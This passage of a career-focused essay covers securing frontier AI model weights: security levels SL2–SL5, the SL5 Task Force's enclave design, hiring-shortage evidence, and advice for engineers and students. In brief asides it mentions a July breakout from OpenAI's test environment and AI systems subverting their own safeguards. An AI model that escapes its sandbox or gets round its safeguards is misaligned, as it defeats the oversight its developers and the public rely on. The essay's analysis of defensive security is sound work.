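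A reasonable guess is that the leading companies have most of SL2 and some of SL3 in place, and are building a few pieces of SL4. At SL3, a company should assume that attackers already have zero-days. The July breakout suggests that OpenAI had not designed its test environment on that assumption.

SL5 is further off. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, aims to enable American AI companies to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force with Philip Reiner, described a group of about 40 people in the May 2025 talk *Security*. By the following March, its technical track had grown to about 100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft standard, though this doesn't commit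 either company to adopting it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has proposed a national effort with the same goal.

The draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They mainly consider a company whose AI does most of its research, so its most valuable model may never go on sale. In their design, all the work happens on a network with no outside connections. Systems that touch the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so a theft would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only while models are much larger than the outputs people need from them.

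Anyone who enters these areas without an escort needs the highest of five levels of vetting, and at least two such people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can stop a state's agents and think companies may need the government's help. They also don't know whether long-distance links between buildings can ever be secure enough. If they can't, a company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Today's training methods may not work under that restriction.

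### Guarding the methods too

A rival that can't get the weights could still take the methods used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Even an output limit that delays the theft of weights for centuries wouldn't stop someone from explaining such an improvement over the phone.

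The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the second of RAND's five levels for insights, this is an informal need-to-know rule. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company should reach only one of them. At the fifth, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Compartmentalisation could slow the work it is meant to protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

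The experts disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The disagreement may partly reflect their experience, since people who have worked in intelligence know more about attacks that never became public.

### Compliance, security and speed

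Critics of security levels argue that such schemes confuse security with following rules, since an attacker needs only one omission in the rules, even if they are perfectly enforced. Gekker and colleagues similarly worry that, without tests of real outcomes, companies will improve their scores more than their defences.

Nevo and his co-authors anticipated some of this in RAND's 2024 report. They wrote that the levels are not a standard and only show roughly what a given degree of protection takes. A company may substitute equivalent measures. The levels also include red-teaming, which can find problems that no rule mentions. From SL3 upwards, the red team tests each layer of defence separately and counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole.

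This is a good answer for a company that wants to know where it is weak. It is less convincing once customers or regulators start asking for a particular level, because the company then has a reason to do the minimum. That shift has begun, as RAND was calling the scheme a security standard by July 2026, and the task force has written its draft as an addition to an official US catalogue of security controls. For the levels to stay meaningful, independent red-teaming would need to count for more than the checklist.

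Security measures also slow research, which gives companies another reason to do the minimum. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for review, and a security team of about 100 people can overrule product managers. In the task force's enclaves, researchers can't write and run code interactively. A company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt confidential computing, because business customers want proof that the AI company can't read their data. Gekker and colleagues suggest public funding for measures that don't appeal to customers in this way.

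The task force aims to let companies prepare now so they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. Signing rules and staff procedures might change that quickly, but buildings and chips take years, so a company would have to pay for that work in advance, without knowing whether it will ever need it.

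## Choosing the career: the shortage of specialists and who should enter

Nevo told Rodriguez that there was an "enormous need" for people who understand cyber and physical security. He particularly wanted people who would prepare for future models, since plenty of experts already do routine security work. He described two kinds of work. Technical staff in AI companies, research organisations and government agencies build secure systems and evaluate what models can do in cyberattacks. Policy staff use their understanding of attacks and defences to write rules. He called this second group a "key bottleneck" for governments, AI companies and think tanks such as RAND.

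In the transcript that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo says only that people in AI security often want more colleagues with security knowledge above all else. He gives no figures for vacancies or for people already in the field. He was also recruiting for RAND, which was hiring for both kinds of work, and the episode's web page advertised one of the jobs. An employer's difficulty in finding staff is reasonable evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how large the shortage is.

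### From a failed search to a priority path

Others had already argued that the field was neglected, with so few people working in it that each new one adds a lot. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a post on security careers for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and had found nobody. Candidates told them it was a seller's market. A talented specialist could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a large technology company, with more prestige than an unusual job at a foundation carried.

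Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that organisations working on catastrophic risks could use between 3 and 15 such people at the time. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would pass 75. They expected the training to be very hard and didn't know how many people would get through it. They suggested the switch only to people who could accept the risk of not finding a relevant job within a couple of years.

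80,000 Hours was more confident when it made information security a priority path in April 2023, 16 months before the Nevo episode. It gave its reasons in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). AI companies often told 80,000 Hours staff that security roles were important and hard to fill. The US government projected that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. The path also had "limited personal downsides", because anyone who failed to get a high-impact job would still have skills that other employers wanted.

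80,000 Hours' 2026 review, *AI security*, includes the Nevo episode in its reading list but makes a narrower recommendation. The review covers protecting AI from outside attackers, stopping AI systems from subverting their own safeguards, and verifying that companies and governments keep to agreements about AI. 80,000 Hours now thinks experienced security professionals fit the path much better than beginners, because learning enough about AI takes less time than learning security. It finds the greatest demand in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the rare person who knows both security and modern machine learning in depth. It describes many AI security jobs as "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools" and considers them useful but "much less neglected". It no longer gives the general job market as a reason to enter the field.

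### Measuring the shortage

The general security job market is large. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Information Security Analysts*, counted 192,900 jobs in 2025 and projects 21% growth by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expects about 14,100 openings a year, of which roughly 10,000 would replace people who leave. The projected growth is well below the 35% that 80,000 Hours cited in 2023.

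Meanwhile, employers are advertising fewer cybersecurity jobs. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, calls this a four-year low. Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, reports that leadership jobs fell especially sharply. But in June 2025 the job-market tracker CyberSeek (2025) calculated that there were about 74 available workers for every 100 that employers wanted.

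These figures are compatible if employers need staff they can't afford. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), based on a survey of 16,029 people in the profession, reports that 33% of organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately and 39% had frozen hiring. ISC2 also stopped publishing its well-known estimate of the workforce gap, because respondents now consider a shortage of skills a bigger problem than a shortage of people. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills. ISC2 sells certifications and SANS sells training, so both benefit if employers believe skills are the bigger problem.

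None of these figures shows whether there is a shortage in Nevo's niche, because it is so small. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against extreme risks, the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time workers. By comparison, one in a thousand American security analysts would be 193 people. If any competent analyst could do the work, a single recruitment campaign could end the shortage. Any shortage must therefore have a more specific cause, such as a lack of people who have defended against states or know AI hardware, or a lack of money to hire them. For the same reason, the fall in general job postings doesn't show that the niche is full, and it may make recruiting easier.

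Chaver calls the research behind the estimate relatively shallow. The category closest to Nevo's concerns, which covers SL5 and security standards for AI companies, has 30 to 40 contributors. That count may already be out of date, because the SL5 Task Force alone is now larger. The estimate also covers only people who advance the field with extreme risks in mind, so it probably leaves out most of the staff who run security at AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, around 20 times Chaver's figure.

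The best count of openings comes from Zurek (2026), *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Information security was among the main skills for 18.7% of all postings and for 48.7% of those at AI companies (314 of 645). Those 314 postings amount to about 105 a year across six companies. The count shows that these companies want security staff, but it doesn't show whether they struggle to hire them, because a job filled within a week counts the same as one open for a year. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, so the companies' overall hiring may be quite different.

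Much of this evidence comes from a small group of connected people. Chaver works for Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which also employed Zabel and Muehlhauser. They discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours before it recommended the path, and 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its 2026 review. Holden Karnofsky, who told the podcast that demand for security people was "crazily out ahead of the supply", co-founded Open Philanthropy. These people know the field well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent groups would be. Data on how long vacancies stay open would be more useful than another expert's impression. There is probably a shortage of experienced people with particular backgrounds, but there is little evidence of a shortage of beginners.

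### Would the companies pay for it anyway?

A company whose weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to protect them. Ladish recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he was one of two people on Anthropic's security team in 2022, and that both worked on it part time. Zurek's figures imply that Anthropic has since advertised about 115 jobs involving security. Someone who joins such a company may just take the place of another good applicant. Zabel and Muehlhauser likewise wrote in 2019 that a new hire could do a lot of good *if* they were better than the person who would otherwise have been hired.

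The usual reply is that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If a stolen model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no connection with the company. A commenter on Bloomfield's older career review for 80,000 Hours described asking the security chief of a large technology company about the harm a leaked AI model could do to the world. The chief's recommendations included cyber insurance for AI companies. RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security might require much more investment, starting immediately, and Chaver sees a large gap between the security the market demands and SL5. The reply is convincing for defences against top state operations, which few customers ask for, but much weaker for everyday security at a rich company.

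Another commenter asked why organisations couldn't just hire ordinary contractors and explain their unusual needs. The first commenter described a company with altruistic goals that tried this. Its contractors wrote security policies to reassure customers, including an instruction to staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The second commenter concluded that a few advisers who help organisations manage contractors might be enough. That may be right for a small nonprofit, but a frontier company is trying to reduce the number of people who can access its weights, and bringing in a series of contractors would increase it.

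### Will AI do the work instead?

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports on research by the AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded. AI systems now sort alerts, compare threat reports and follow standard procedures, work that used to take up much of a security analyst's day. In the G7 countries, postings with senior titles grew by 65.0% in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. Junior titles made up 0.7% of all postings. The share of all postings that required AI skills had doubled in a year to 28.5%. The gap between senior and junior hiring is what one would expect if AI were the cause, though it may not be.

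*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) points out that very few programmes train people for AI security and suggests starting more. It adds that their value depends on how models like Anthropic's Mythos change security work, which nobody seems to have forecast well.

Models already find software flaws in large numbers, so a career that consists only of finding flaws looks risky. Vetting staff, inspecting buildings and hardware, and persuading managers to accept delays should last longer as parts of the job. A company also has a reason to keep people involved in guarding its weights, since one of the threats is that its own models will misbehave. Still, anyone who needs five years of training is betting on what the work will look like by then, which is much riskier than it was when Nevo gave the interview.

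### Could better security be useless or harmful?

In *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put to Karnofsky the argument that defence is futile, suggesting that a state could easily pay for a theft even if defenders raised the price to a billion dollars. Karnofsky replied that attackers bungle difficult operations, and that a delay of a few months matters when models improve quickly. A state might also hold back if it risked getting caught. These are good reasons to value partial success, but a delay doesn't help much if the thief wants an old model that is still dangerous.

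Chaver agrees it is reasonable to worry that better security could concentrate power or provoke a rival to strike first. A company with secure weights can keep a powerful capability to itself, and 80,000 Hours concedes that even secure and well-behaved AI could help whoever controls it to seize power. Bloomfield argues that defensive work is relatively safe because a hack often hurts outsiders who trusted the company, even if the company does little good. This is true of customers' private data, but it is less reassuring about weights if the main danger comes from the company that owns them.

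80,000 Hours argued in 2023 that poor security could worsen races between developers and let reckless groups obtain models that careful ones had built. In 2026 it added that countries can't trust an agreement to limit AI unless they can check what the others are running, which requires secure hardware. It is unclear whether better security would slow the race overall. Someone who thinks a particular company should not be building its models has a good reason not to protect them, and could work on verification instead.

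### An engineer with ten years in security

An engineer who has spent ten years securing cloud infrastructure at a large technology company is close to the ideal candidate. 80,000 Hours names infrastructure security as one of the scarcest skills, and Chaver wants mid-career engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers and national security. She should start applying now, before doing any retraining, and she risks little by trying because she can apply without resigning.

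While applying for jobs, she could take a week-long AI security bootcamp or attend the AI Security Forum conference. Heron, which specialises in security careers, offers advice and a research fellowship. Coefficient Giving funds career transitions. It would also help to show that she can write software, which 129 of the 314 security postings at AI companies in Zurek's data required.

| Employer | What she might do there | Main drawback |
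|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Protect the systems that hold the weights, for high pay | Urgent short-term work, and strong competition for some jobs |
| Government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute | Evaluate models and advise on policy | Lower pay, and some jobs require citizenship or a clearance |
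| Think tanks, such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Define problems and propose standards | Somebody else has to carry out the proposals |
| Specialist organisations, such as Irregular and the SL5 Task Force | Develop and test defences that companies don't yet have | The companies may never adopt them |

An AI company is probably her best choice if the job involves the weights and the security team has real authority. Bloomfield warns that many organisations have security departments mainly to comply with regulations, and that staff often realise they achieve very little. She could ask interviewers when the security team last delayed a product and what the company fixed after its last red-team exercise. If nobody can give an example, she should look elsewhere.

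She may be a poor fit if she wants close supervision or experienced colleagues to learn from. 80,000 Hours warns that many of the smaller organisations have few people with practical security experience, and that much of what she builds may never get used. She would also have fewer options if she can't work in the United States or Britain. The case would be much weaker if she had spent the ten years on compliance audits. Zorz reports that compliance roles make up a growing share of the general market, so she might do better staying there.

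### A student

A computer science student who graduates in 2028 and needs four years of practice will be ready in 2032, at least three years after the SL5 Task Force's target date. Specialists may still be needed then, but a student shouldn't count on that when choosing a degree.

The cheapest first step is to try the work. Bloomfield recommends free online exercises, followed by courses on networks, operating systems and hardware, at least one course in machine learning, and a part-time IT job. 80,000 Hours suggests specialising early in a narrow subject, such as one method of verifying hardware, or joining a leading academic group. It also recommends research fellowships such as MATS, Astra and SPAR, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A student who made five applications with a 3% chance each would have about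 a 14% chance of getting at least one place, if the decisions were independent, so it would be unwise to plan a career around getting one.

For the first job, Bloomfield advises choosing an employer that already does security well and can teach it, such as a technology company, a bank or a specialist security firm. Small organisations with important missions often can't train beginners. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested Google, or government agencies such as the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ, though the people they consulted disagreed about the best route. Junior security openings are scarce, so a job in software or cloud infrastructure that includes some security work is a sensible alternative. The student could move into security later, or stay in that job if AI has taken over much of the security work by then.

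*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter, is more encouraging and says readers don't need ten years of experience to contribute. But that advice is about AI safety in general, and 80,000 Hours' review of AI security puts much more weight on experience.

The student is probably a poor fit if looking for ways to break a system still feels like a chore after a few weekends of exercises. A student who likes the subject but prefers writing to engineering could aim for the policy jobs Nevo described, though those also require a solid technical grounding. If the student has not found a security job by graduation, they should take the best engineering job on offer and apply again after a few years.
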